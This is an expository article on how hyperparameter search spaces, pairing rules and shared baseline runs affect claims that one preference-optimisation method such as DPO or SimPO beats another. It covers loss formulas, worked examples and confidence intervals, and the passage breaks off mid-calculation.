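# Reporting comparisons of preference-optimisation methods whose results depend on hyperparameters

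## How preference-optimisation methods are trained, tuned and compared

Preference-optimisation methods train a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has judged one response to be better. Developers usually apply them after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which most later work uses as its baseline. Researchers have since proposed many variants, whose results all depend on hyperparameters, the numbers that an experimenter fixes before training starts. A variant may beat DPO at one learning rate and lose to it at another. Authors therefore often report the number of hyperparameter combinations in which their method performed better. How informative this count is depends on what the hyperparameters do in each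 method, how the scores are produced and which comparison the authors ran.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, each prompt was a Reddit post, and human labellers chose between two summaries of it. Other researchers use a model to choose. For some of their pairs in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses per prompt and kept the ones that a scoring model rated highest and lowest.

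Training starts from a pre-trained model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good responses. DPO also uses a frozen copy of this SFT model, called the reference model, to measure how far training has moved the new model from its starting point.

DPO grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to earn a high reward. The quantity they maximise is the reward minus a penalty, and the penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the steps that lead from there to DPO. For any reward function $r$, the best possible model under this objective takes the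 reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. However, under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels. Fitting the remaining expression to the pairs by maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss, written here for a single pair:

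$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\bigr),\qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. The log-ratio of the two probabilities, $\rho(y)$, is positive if the response has become more likely than it was under the SFT model. The logistic function, $\sigma$, maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the log-ratio of the preferred response rises relative to that of the dispreferred one, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs in the dataset.

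### What β and the learning rate do

A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for any β. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of $y_w$ by 5 and lowers that of $y_l$ by 5. With β = 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 1 and the loss for this pair drops to 0.31. With β = 0.01, the expression is only 0.1 and the loss is still 0.64. A model with the smaller β must therefore move ten times as far from the reference to reach the same loss.

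The learning rate sets how much the optimiser changes the parameters after each batch of pairs. The model barely changes if the rate is too low, and it can lose abilities or produce repetitive text if the rate is too high.

The effects of β and the learning rate overlap because β multiplies the gradient, the direction and size of the proposed parameter change. Changing β therefore also changes the effective speed of learning. According to the analysis in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), when the learning rate is fixed, the distance the model moves from the reference is small at very low β, rises to a peak as β increases, and then falls. A lower β thus means more movement only over part of the range. With plain gradient descent, shrinking the gradient is equivalent to lowering the learning rate. Adam, the optimiser that Meng and colleagues use, divides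 out much of any constant factor in the gradient, so the overlap should be weaker with Adam.

The usual pattern appears in *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), where a language model rewrites a molecule to improve its properties while keeping it similar to the original. Higher learning rates generally produced more successful rewrites but reduced similarity. Raising β modestly restored similarity but produced fewer successes.

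### SimPO and its different β

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, drops the reference model from the loss. Meng and colleagues replace the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a single pair the loss becomes

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\bigr),\qquad a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}.$$

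The new symbols are $a(y)$, the average log-probability, $|y|$, the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$, the target margin. The margin sets how far the scaled average for the preferred response must exceed that for the other response before $\sigma$ reaches one half. Meng and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ improved the responses at first and then made them worse. Since $\gamma$ applies after the multiplication by $\beta$, it requires a gap of $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability, so the two are best tuned together.

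SimPO's β multiplies an average over tokens, whereas DPO's multiplies a ratio of whole-response probabilities. Suppose both responses in the earlier example, with changes of +5 and −5, are 200 tokens long. DPO with β = 0.01 turns the total change of 10 into 0.1. SimPO first divides the 10 by 200, giving 0.05, so it needs β = 2 to reach the same 0.1. For 1,000-token responses, it would need β = 10. This is why Meng and colleagues searched DPO's β between 0.01 and 0.1 but SimPO's between 2.0 and 2.5, and why it makes no sense to match the two methods at equal β. SimPO's loss contains no penalty for leaving the reference model, so its β is not the weight of one. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, a higher β still reduced the KL divergence for both methods, though more sharply for DPO.

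### Settings, runs and seeds

A setting is one combination of hyperparameter values, such as a learning rate of 5e-7 (0.0000005) with β = 0.1. The search space consists of all the settings that may be tried for a method in a study. For example, crossing four learning rates with three values of β gives a search space of twelve settings for DPO. A run is one training of one method at one setting with one random seed. The seed is the number that initialises the random-number generator, so it determines the order of the training pairs and any other random choices. Two runs at the same setting with different seeds produce somewhat different models.

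Researchers have changed their minds about how much hyperparameter settings matter. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO's good performance with almost no tuning as an advantage, and said they had not meaningfully tuned β. A year later, Meng and colleagues called tuning crucial for all the methods they tried, including DPO. They suspected that earlier researchers had underestimated its importance and so reported baselines that were weaker than they could have been. Experiments that train DPO at many settings, covered in a later section, support this concern.

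### Three kinds of score

Most papers on chat models report a win rate, the proportion of test prompts on which a judge, usually a large language model, prefers one model's answer to another's. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, which has 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own answer to the same prompt. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and uses an older GPT-4 as the baseline. The win rates in a table therefore usually compare each method with the same baseline, not with the other methods. A win rate differs from the share of winning settings, which is a proportion of hyperparameter settings rather than prompts.

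Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of summaries with people's. In the comparison that involved DPO, GPT-4's choices matched those of human raters 67% of the time, and the raters' choices matched one another's 65% of the time. DPO's win rate under GPT-4 depended on the prompt. It was 47% when they asked GPT-4 only for the better summary and 54% when they also asked for the more concise one, compared with 58% among the human raters. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. AlpacaEval 2 offers a length-controlled win rate to correct for this bias towards length.

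Scoring responses with a reward model takes fewer resources. The model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, which can be averaged over all test prompts. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a small reward model in this way in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* because they had many runs to evaluate. They also used it to calculate a win rate, which is how often a trained model's response scored higher than the SFT model's. A few extreme scores can distort the average but have little effect on the win rate. Both measures are limited by the quality of the reward model.

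Exact-match accuracy is the proportion of questions on which the model's final answer matches the known correct answer, so it doesn't require a judge. It suits tasks such as the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark.

The choice of score can decide which setting looks best. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with SimPO at several learning rates. At 4e-7, its length-controlled win rate in conversation was 38.8%, and its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K was 77.9%, close to the 78.5% it had before this training. At 1e-6, the win rate was higher, at 53.7%, but the accuracy was only 57.4%. They saw hardly any effect of the learning rate on Google's Gemma 2, so the trade-off does not apply to every model.

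### Three kinds of comparison

Ahrabian and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers tune their new method but leave the baseline at fixed, default settings. Someone who already uses the baseline at its defaults can learn from this comparison whether switching to the new method and tuning it would be worthwhile. However, the comparison cannot establish whether the new loss is better, because the gap mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of tuning. The defaults may also suit the experiment badly. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained DPO on a dense grid of settings and found that the best learning rate varies with model size and that good settings do not transfer from one training dataset to another.

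Sensitivity checks can have a milder form of the same imbalance. An appendix to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) covers twelve configurations of the new method, with three learning rates and two training lengths for each of two versions, while the related baselines keep their own settings. This design serves the stated purpose of showing how sensitive the new method is, but it would not support a claim that the new method is less sensitive than the baselines.

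Other authors tune every method and compare the best result of each. Meng and colleagues searched the same four learning rates for every method, along with β, γ or any other hyperparameters the method required. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, went further and used one search space for all their methods, with at least six values of β and four learning rates in each scenario. This required adding a β to two methods that lacked one. Tuning every method is suited to finding which one can score higher for someone able to search as widely as the authors did, provided that neither method had a larger tuning budget.

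Many users cannot search that widely and need to know how well a method is likely to perform at a setting picked with little or no search. Estimating this requires scoring both methods over many settings and comparing the whole spread of results. Ahrabian and colleagues did so for DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised version of DPO, and found that the methods' best scores were similar but their scores differed more at weaker settings. Counting the settings at which each method wins is useful for this kind of comparison, but the count is weak evidence of which method has the higher peak, since a method can lose at most settings and still achieve the best score.

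### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

A score from a limited sample is an estimate, and its standard error is the typical distance between that estimate and the value an unlimited sample would give. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods did not really differ. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a true difference of a given size, usually by producing a p-value below 0.05.

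Meng and colleagues, for example, report that SimPO had a raw win rate of 40.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO had 37.9%, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.4 points (listed in the paper as the standard deviation of the win rate, which is the same quantity), so the 95% intervals, 37.8 to 43.2 and 35.2 to 40.6, overlap. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap of 2.6 points has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.4^2+1.4^2}\approx 2.0$ and a p-value of about 0.19. If the true gap were 2.6 points, a test like this would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The true gap would have to be about 5.5 points for the test to have the customary 80% power.

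The assumption of independence is probably too cautious, because both models answered the same 805 prompts, and comparing them prompt by prompt would usually give a smaller standard error. The example is also not typical of the whole paper. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the gap was 8.3 points, far more than the choice of prompts could explain. But in both cases the standard error covers only the choice of prompts, not how much retraining with another seed would change either win rate.

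## What a share of winning settings measures

The claim that a new method beat DPO in 80% of settings can mean three things. Researchers may have compared the two methods at the same settings, compared every setting of one with every setting of the other, or compared every setting of the new method with a single DPO run. The same scores can give very different percentages depending on which comparison they made, and each percentage also depends on which settings they tried.

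### Three pairing rules

Call the new method A and the baseline B. Let $A_i$ be A's score at the $i$-th of its $n$ settings and $B_j$ be B's score at the $j$-th of its $m$ settings. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The matched share is the proportion of settings at which A scores higher than B when both use that setting. It requires the same search space for both methods, so $n=m$:

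$$S_{\text{matched}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[A_i>B_i]$$

The random-pair share is the probability that A scores higher if someone picks a setting for A at random and, independently, a setting for B at random. Statisticians call it the Mann–Whitney probability, after the rank test that uses the same count of pairs:

$$S_{\text{random}}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[A_i>B_j]$$

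The fixed-baseline share is the proportion of A's settings that beat one particular run of B, whose score is $b$:

$$S_{\text{fixed}}(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[A_i>b]$$

The random-pair share is the average of the fixed-baseline shares over all of B's runs, so the share measured against a single run can be far above or below it.

### An invented example

Suppose that researchers train both methods at three learning rates and three values of β, and that β makes no difference to either score. These numbers are invented:

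| Learning rate | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52 | 50 | +2 |
| Middle | 55 | 56 | −1 |
| High | 45 | 40 | +5 |

A wins at the low and high learning rates for every β, so the matched share is 6 of 9, or 67%. For the random-pair share, A's 52 and 55 each beat B's 50 and 40, and A's 45 beats only B's 40. A therefore wins in five of the nine combinations of learning rates, or 45 of the 81 pairs of settings (56%). The fixed-baseline share is 0% against B's best run, because no setting of A reaches 56. It is 67% against B's run at the low rate and 100% against B's run at the high rate.

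All these percentages are correct, and someone who can afford to tune both methods should still choose B, which has the higher peak.

The matched and random-pair shares differ most when the setting affects the score much more than the method does. If A scored 0.1 points above B at every setting in the table, the matched share would be 100% and the random-pair share 67%. The random-pair share would fall towards 50% as the researchers added more learning rates with clearly different scores.

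### Shares against a single baseline run

The fixed-baseline share takes the least compute to produce because it needs only one run of B. In the sensitivity check in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, the new method's answers earned a higher average reward than DPO's in eleven of twelve configurations. All twelve comparisons use the same DPO answers, from a run of 104 updates, although half of the new method's configurations trained for only 52 updates. The result suggests that the new method's advantage over that DPO run doesn't depend on one lucky learning rate. It isn't evidence that DPO would lose at eleven of twelve settings, because the comparison includes only one DPO setting.

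A count of benchmark wins can look like a share of winning settings. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares its method with a DPO baseline on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The main table covers the 21 combinations that used UltraFeedback for training, and the method's win rate against DPO exceeds 50% in 19 of them. The method used its default recipe throughout, so this count reflects how well one recipe carries over to other models and benchmarks, not how sensitive the method is to hyperparameters.

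### When settings cannot be matched

The matched share makes sense only if the same setting does the same thing in both methods. This is not true of β in DPO and SimPO, where it multiplies quantities on different scales. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched seven values of β from 0.005 to 1.0 for DPO, but 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. The two searches have no β value in common, so their settings cannot be matched.

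Researchers can try to convert one β into another. One version of the method in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* divides log-ratios by response length. To compensate, the paper multiplies the original β of 0.05 by a typical length in the training data, which gives 18.225 for a dataset with a typical length of 364.5 tokens and 13.6 for one with 272. The two versions agree exactly only for pairs in which both responses have the typical length. A matched share based on such a conversion would rest on an approximation that changes with the dataset.

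Methods also differ in how many hyperparameters they have. SimPO has a target margin γ, which DPO lacks, and Cho and colleagues add four controls to the DPO loss. The search ranges listed in *ξ-DPO* (2026) include three values of β for DPO. For R-DPO, a variant that corrects for response length, they include the same three values crossed with four values of an extra parameter α. Each DPO run therefore shares its β with four R-DPO runs, so the two methods cannot be compared at the same setting. Comparing the DPO run with all four reuses it as a fixed baseline four times, while comparing it only with the best of the four gives R-DPO four attempts for every one of DPO's.

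Even a shared learning rate may affect methods differently, since one loss can move the model further than another.

The random-pair share avoids the problem because it can be computed from two lists of scores alone. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) introduces RDPO and ML-RDPO, two variants of DPO that also learn from numerical ratings of the responses. The paper lists AlpacaEval win rates for five values of RDPO's parameter β₁ and five values of ML-RDPO's parameter V. ML-RDPO scores higher in 16 of the 25 possible pairs, a random-pair share of 64%, yet the two variants' best scores are almost identical at 23.45% and 23.38%. However, the share depends on both search spaces, and widening either one can change it.

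### Range, spacing and weights

Adding a setting to a grid changes a method's best score only if the new setting beats all the others, but it can change the share of winning settings even if nobody would use the new one. In the invented example, dropping the high learning rate reduces the matched share from 67% to 50%, although neither method had its best result at that rate.

| Settings counted | Matched | Random-pair | Fixed, against B's best |
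|---|---|---|---|
| All three rates, equal weights | 67% | 56% | 0% |
| Low and middle rates only | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All three rates, half the weight on the middle one | 50% | 44% | 0% |

The right range of settings is hard to know in advance. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues trained all their main models at learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6, and extended this range where a model size seemed to need it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting with the highest combined score on chat benchmarks had a learning rate of 4e-7, lower than all three shared rates. A share of winning settings calculated from those three rates alone would have left out the best region for that model.

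A range can also extend too far. Ahrabian and colleagues widened their ranges until scores levelled off or varied extremely. This makes a search less likely to miss the peak, but it doesn't determine how many poor settings a share should include. If A deteriorates more slowly than B at high learning rates, each additional high rate adds a win for A, like its 45 against B's 40 in the example. Such a win matters to someone who might set the rate too high by accident, but hardly at all to someone who would notice the bad result and lower the rate.

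Grid spacing affects the matched share even when the range is fixed. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) describes preference-optimisation methods as extremely sensitive to the learning rate and uses eight evenly spaced rates from 1e-6 to 8e-6. A grid that doubles at each step, as Mahadik and colleagues' core does, would cover the same range with 1e-6, 2e-6, 4e-6 and 8e-6. If A beats B only at rates above 4e-6, the matched share is 50% on the evenly spaced grid and 25% on the doubling grid.

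Weights make these choices explicit. In the formula for the matched share, a weight $w_i$ for each setting replaces the factor $1/n$, and the weights sum to one. For the random-pair share, each method has its own set of weights, and the weight of a pair is the product of the two. Equal weighting is also a choice, because it puts the most weight where the grid is densest. In the last row of the table, raising the middle rate's weight from one third to one half lowers the random-pair share from 56% to 44%, which makes B the more likely winner.

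A share of winning settings is harder to interpret when the search adapted to its own results. In *Pre-DPO*, the search for DPO tried all seven values of β at one learning rate, then four more learning rates at the two best values of β. Ten of the fifteen runs therefore use one of those two values. A share counted over all fifteen would mostly describe DPO after some tuning, so it would be a poor measure of how an untuned choice performs.

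### Opposite conclusions from different search spaces

The search space can also reverse a conclusion about best scores. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed this for optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. They repeated a 2017 experiment by Ashia Wilson and colleagues, in which a network learned to classify small photographs. The optimisers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD); Heavy Ball, which adds momentum to SGD; and Adam, which also rescales the step for each parameter.

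Cooper and colleagues first searched over learning rates and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. They trained the network five times at each setting. The best SGD and Heavy Ball runs were more accurate than the best Adam run, and the gap was statistically significant. They then also searched over ε, a constant in the denominator of Adam's update that is normally tiny. When ε is large enough, Adam's rescaling of each parameter's update nearly disappears, and Adam behaves much like Heavy Ball. In this wider search, the best runs of all three optimisers had essentially the same accuracy. This contradicts the claim that SGD and Heavy Ball outperform Adam, but it doesn't show that Adam is better. A significance test only compares runs from the chosen search space, so it could not have revealed that the first search was too narrow.

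In a second experiment in their appendix, the ranking did reverse. They trained a small language model with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov, another optimiser that uses momentum. Nesterov did better when they tried nine learning rates (1, 5, 10 and so on up to 40), but Heavy Ball did better when they tried only four of those (10, 20, 30 and 40). They ran each combination of optimiser and set of learning rates ten times.

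The defence they propose starts from an imaginary demon that wants to mislead the reader. The demon can run any searches that fit within an expected time $t$, choose their grids and seeds, and discard unwanted results. A procedure for drawing conclusions is "$t$-non-deceptive" if the demon cannot use it to obtain both a conclusion $p$ and its opposite:

$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}p\;\wedge\;\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}\neg p\right)$$

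Here $\mathcal{B}p$ means that the procedure concludes $p$, and $\Diamond_t$ means that the demon can bring this about within time $t$. A cautious researcher can satisfy the condition by accepting $p$ only if the results support it and the demon could not have produced results supporting the opposite.

Checking every search the demon might run is usually impractical, so Cooper and colleagues offer a version based on random search. The researcher draws $K\times R$ settings at random, splits them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this procedure is $t$-non-deceptive if $R is large enough and the differences between the permitted sampling distributions are bounded. The required $R$ grows with the square root of the demon's time budget, so an honest researcher needs much less computing time than the demon.

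In their own test, they relaxed the unanimity requirement. They trained the network 200 times with each optimiser, repeatedly drew small random subsets of the results, and recorded what the majority in each subset implied. About 79% of the subsets implied that SGD does not outperform Adam, which was enough for a conclusion at a threshold of 75% agreement but not at 80%. For Heavy Ball against Adam, the figure was 83%, which was enough at 80% but not at 90%. These percentages are proportions of random subsets, not the share of hyperparameter settings in which an optimiser won.

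The guarantee covers only consistency within the permitted search spaces, and Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the conclusion is true. Before the test, they had moved the range for ε upwards until Adam's accuracy began to fall. If they had permitted only small values of ε, the same defence could have consistently supported the claim that Adam is worse. They advise explaining how the search space was chosen and extending it to values at which performance starts to degrade. Researchers can run a similar check on a share of winning settings by recalculating it with different weights or without the outermost values, which requires no new training.

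### Sizes of wins, ties and diverged runs

A share counts a narrow win and a large one equally. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, the SFT model has a win rate of 15.11%. Both new variants beat it at four of their five settings, so both have a fixed-baseline share of 80%. The differences behind that figure, in percentage points and from worst to best, are:

| Variant | Differences from the SFT model | Median |
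|---|---|---|
| ML-RDPO | −12.68, +2.57, +3.96, +4.48, +8.34 | +3.96 |
| RDPO | −3.43, +0.06, +0.93, +2.72, +8.27 | +0.93 |

ML-RDPO usually gains more, but its one loss is severe. One of RDPO's four wins is a gain of 0.06 points, though each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Counts of wins across benchmarks also leave out the size of each win. The 19 wins in Cho and colleagues' table include win rates of 50.06% and 77.50%.

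The formulas above count exact ties as losses for A. The usual alternative is to count each tie as half a win, by adding $\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[A_i=B_i]$ to each term of the matched share and the equivalent to the others, so that A's share over B and B's share over A sum to 100%. One of the twelve configurations in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* has a win rate against DPO of exactly 50.00%. The share of winning settings by win rate is therefore 11 of 12, or 92%, if the tie counts as a loss, and 96% if it counts as half a win. The same configuration is a clear loss by average reward, which is 0.323 below DPO's. Researchers who also want to treat very small differences as ties should set the threshold before they see the results.

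A run diverges when training breaks down, for example because the loss becomes infinite. Diverged runs may leave no usable score, but dropping them favours whichever method fails more often. Suppose B had diverged at the high learning rate in the invented example. Omitting that rate would reduce A's matched share from 67% to 50%. Ranking a diverged run below every completed run would keep the share at 67%. If both methods diverge at a setting, this ranking gives a tie.

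A model that finishes training should keep its score even if it is practically useless. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports a baseline trained with β-DPO whose answers averaged 8,445 characters and whose length-controlled win rate was 0.49%, against 16.39% for DPO. There is no sharp boundary between a bad run and a broken one, so researchers who exclude runs should state the criterion and the number excluded for each method.

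### What a share can tell someone with little compute

Despite these problems, a share can indicate what to expect from a setting chosen with little or no search, which best scores cannot. Such a choice is risky. In the experiments of Ahrabian and colleagues, many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. At 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues found a gap of about 295 points between the best and worst settings in Elo, a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons. With that gap, the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The worst settings also scored below the SFT model, so a user who picked one of them could have done better by skipping preference optimisation.

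The appropriate pairing rule depends on the user's situation. Someone who is choosing between two unfamiliar methods and can run either one only once needs the random-pair share. Someone who already has a DPO pipeline and wants to replace the loss but keep the learning rate and β needs the matched share, provided those settings carry over. Someone who has a finished DPO model and can run the new method only once needs the fixed-baseline share against that model.

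One objection to weighting every setting in a grid equally is that people rarely choose settings at random. They copy them from a published recipe, and Mahadik and colleagues note that developers often reuse such recipes for related models. The weights should therefore reflect likely choices, with most of the weight on published defaults and their neighbours, and the comparison should show how the share changes under other weights. A user who can try several settings needs a tuning curve instead, which shows the expected best score for each number of settings tried.

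### What to print beside a share

Readers can interpret a share only if the authors also report:

- the pairing rule, and for a fixed baseline, the setting of the baseline run and how they chose it
- the search space of each method, with every value tried, the reasons for the range and spacing, and any settings added after seeing results
- the weights, including a statement that they are equal if that is the case
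- the numbers of wins, losses, ties and diverged runs, which readers also need for judging the uncertainty of the share
- the distribution of the differences in score, or the full list of scores for both methods if there are too many pairs to show.

Two sentences are enough to report the invented example: "A scored higher than B at 6 of 9 matched settings (three learning rates crossed with three values of β, equally weighted), with no ties or diverged runs. At every β, A's score minus B's was +2, −1 and +5 points at the low, middle and high learning rates, respectively."

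## How much certainty a count of winning settings carries

A share of winning settings is an estimate, because each model's score depends partly on its random seed. The number of settings is a poor guide to how reliable that estimate is. If researchers compare every setting with the same baseline run, an unlucky seed for that run can produce wins in almost every setting. If they train a new baseline for each setting, random variation can hide a real advantage. Two sweeps from 2026, both with shares above 90%, show how much the design matters.

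### Two sweeps with one DPO reference each

PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, estimates during training whether the label on each preference pair is correct, reversed or uninformative, and adjusts the DPO loss to match. They tested four values for each of six hyperparameters of this correction, such as its maximum strength and the length of an initial phase of ordinary DPO, changing one at a time for 24 settings in total. At each setting they trained a Qwen2.5-7B model and averaged its win rates against a DPO model on three benchmarks. All 24 averages were above 50%, ranging from 52.9% to 64.4% with a mean of 59.3%.

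DPO has none of these six hyperparameters, and the sweep includes only one DPO setting. Both methods used a learning rate of 1e-5 and a β of 0.01 throughout, so the sweep does not show whether PLC-DPO would keep its lead at another learning rate or β. Cho and colleagues mention no repeated seeds for the sweep. They conclude only that the improvement does not come from a single favourable setting, and the results support this.

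The sweep in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* varies the learning rate. The paper's method, UNM-DPO, uses human ratings of how much better one response is than the other and rescales the loss for each prompt by a learned factor. Eleven of the twelve configurations described earlier earned a higher average reward than a single DPO run. All models answered the same 224 prompts, and all training runs used seed 42.

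The paper does not use these results to rank configurations, and it leaves wider replication across seeds to future work. Its 95% interval for each win rate accounts for the choice of prompts but not for retraining. Only four of the twelve intervals exclude 50%. The reward differences are uncertain too. For two further UNM-DPO models, trained with other margin strengths and tested on the same prompts, the intervals for the reward differences extended about one point in each direction. Ten of the twelve differences in the sweep are smaller than one point.

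### The textbook calculation

The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in the share of winning settings is to treat each setting as an independent trial with the same chance of a win. The usual 95% interval is then the observed share $\hat p$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of settings. This formula works badly for counts such as 11 wins in 12, where it gives an upper limit of 107%, and 24 wins in 24, where it gives an interval from 100% to 100% because $1-\hat p$ is zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which concerns tests of AI agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson interval for this reason.

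The Wilson interval contains every true share $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from $\theta$ instead of $\hat p$. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out, this condition is a quadratic equation in $\theta$, and its two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

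The interval runs from 64.6% to 98.5% for 11 of 12 and from 86.2% to 100% for 24 of 24. The alternative Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It gives 61.5% to 99.8% for 11 of 12 and a lower limit of 85.8% for 24 of 24, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

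The sign test uses the same model of independent trials. It gives the probability of getting at least the observed number of wins if each setting were equally likely to be a win or a loss. Of the $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible sequences of wins and losses in twelve settings, 13 contain eleven or more wins, so the probability is 0.3%. For 24 wins in 24 settings, the probability is one in 16.8 million.

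These numbers are weaker evidence than they would be if the trials were independent, because every comparison in both sweeps involves the same DPO answers. If that DPO run happened to turn out badly, a win became more likely at every setting.

### One baseline run in every comparison

Suppose that the new method is no better than DPO, that none of its settings is better than another, and that scores differ only through random variation. A sweep of twelve settings against one DPO run then consists of thirteen equally good runs. Each of the thirteen is equally likely to have the lowest score, and equally likely to have the second lowest, and so on. The number of wins, $K$, depends only on where the DPO run falls in this ranking. With $n$ settings,

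$$P(K=k)=\frac{1}{n+1}\qquad\text{for } k=0,1,\dots,n.$$

Twelve wins out of twelve are therefore as likely as six. The probability of eleven or more wins is 2/13, or 15%, about fifty times the sign test's figure. For 24 settings, the probability of winning all 24 is 1/25, or 4%. If losing all 24 would have been equally noteworthy, the probability of one or the other is 8%.

This result requires only that the runs be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them would leave the probabilities unchanged. The scores need not follow a normal distribution, and every run can use the same test prompts. Head-to-head win rates, as in the PLC-DPO sweep, may not give a consistent ranking, because run 1 can beat run 2, which beats run 3, which beats run 1. But at most one of 25 runs can lose to all the others, so the probability that a given run does so is still at most 1/25.

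Exchangeability can fail in ways that make lopsided counts even more likely. The twelve UNM-DPO runs share one set of learned scaling factors, which the researchers fitted using five auxiliary models, so any luck in that fitting affects all twelve. If the UNM-DPO runs had nearly identical scores and only the DPO score varied, the result would almost always be all wins or all losses, each with a probability of about one half.

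The shared run also limits how much the average difference can reveal. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a score when the same setting is trained with different seeds (in the DPO loss, the same letter stood for the logistic function), and assume it is the same for both methods. The difference at setting $i$ is $D_i=A_i-b$, where $b$ is the score of the only baseline run. Its variance is $\sigma^2+\sigma^2=2\sigma^2$. Two differences $D_i$ and $D_j$ have the random variation of $b$ in common, so their covariance is $\sigma^2$. Their correlation is therefore

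$$r=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}=0.5.$$

The effective sample size is the number of independent differences that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The effective number of independent comparisons is 1.8 for twelve settings and 1.9 for 24, and it would stay below 2 however many settings the researchers added. Adding settings averages out the random variation in the new method's runs, but not the variation in the one DPO run they are all compared with.

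Wins and losses are slightly less correlated than the differences. If two settings are exactly as good as the baseline, both beat it when the baseline run is the worst of the three, which has a probability of 1/3. Independent comparisons would give 1/4. The correlation between wins at two settings is therefore 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the differences, and the effective number of trials is 2.6 for twelve settings and 2.8 for 24. With these numbers, the lower Wilson limit falls from 65% to about 34% for the UNM-DPO count, and from 86% to about 42% for PLC-DPO. The Wilson formula is crude for so few trials, but both intervals now include 50%.

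The quickest remedy is to train the baseline more than once. If researchers compare $n$ settings with the average of $m$ baseline runs, the variance of the average difference is

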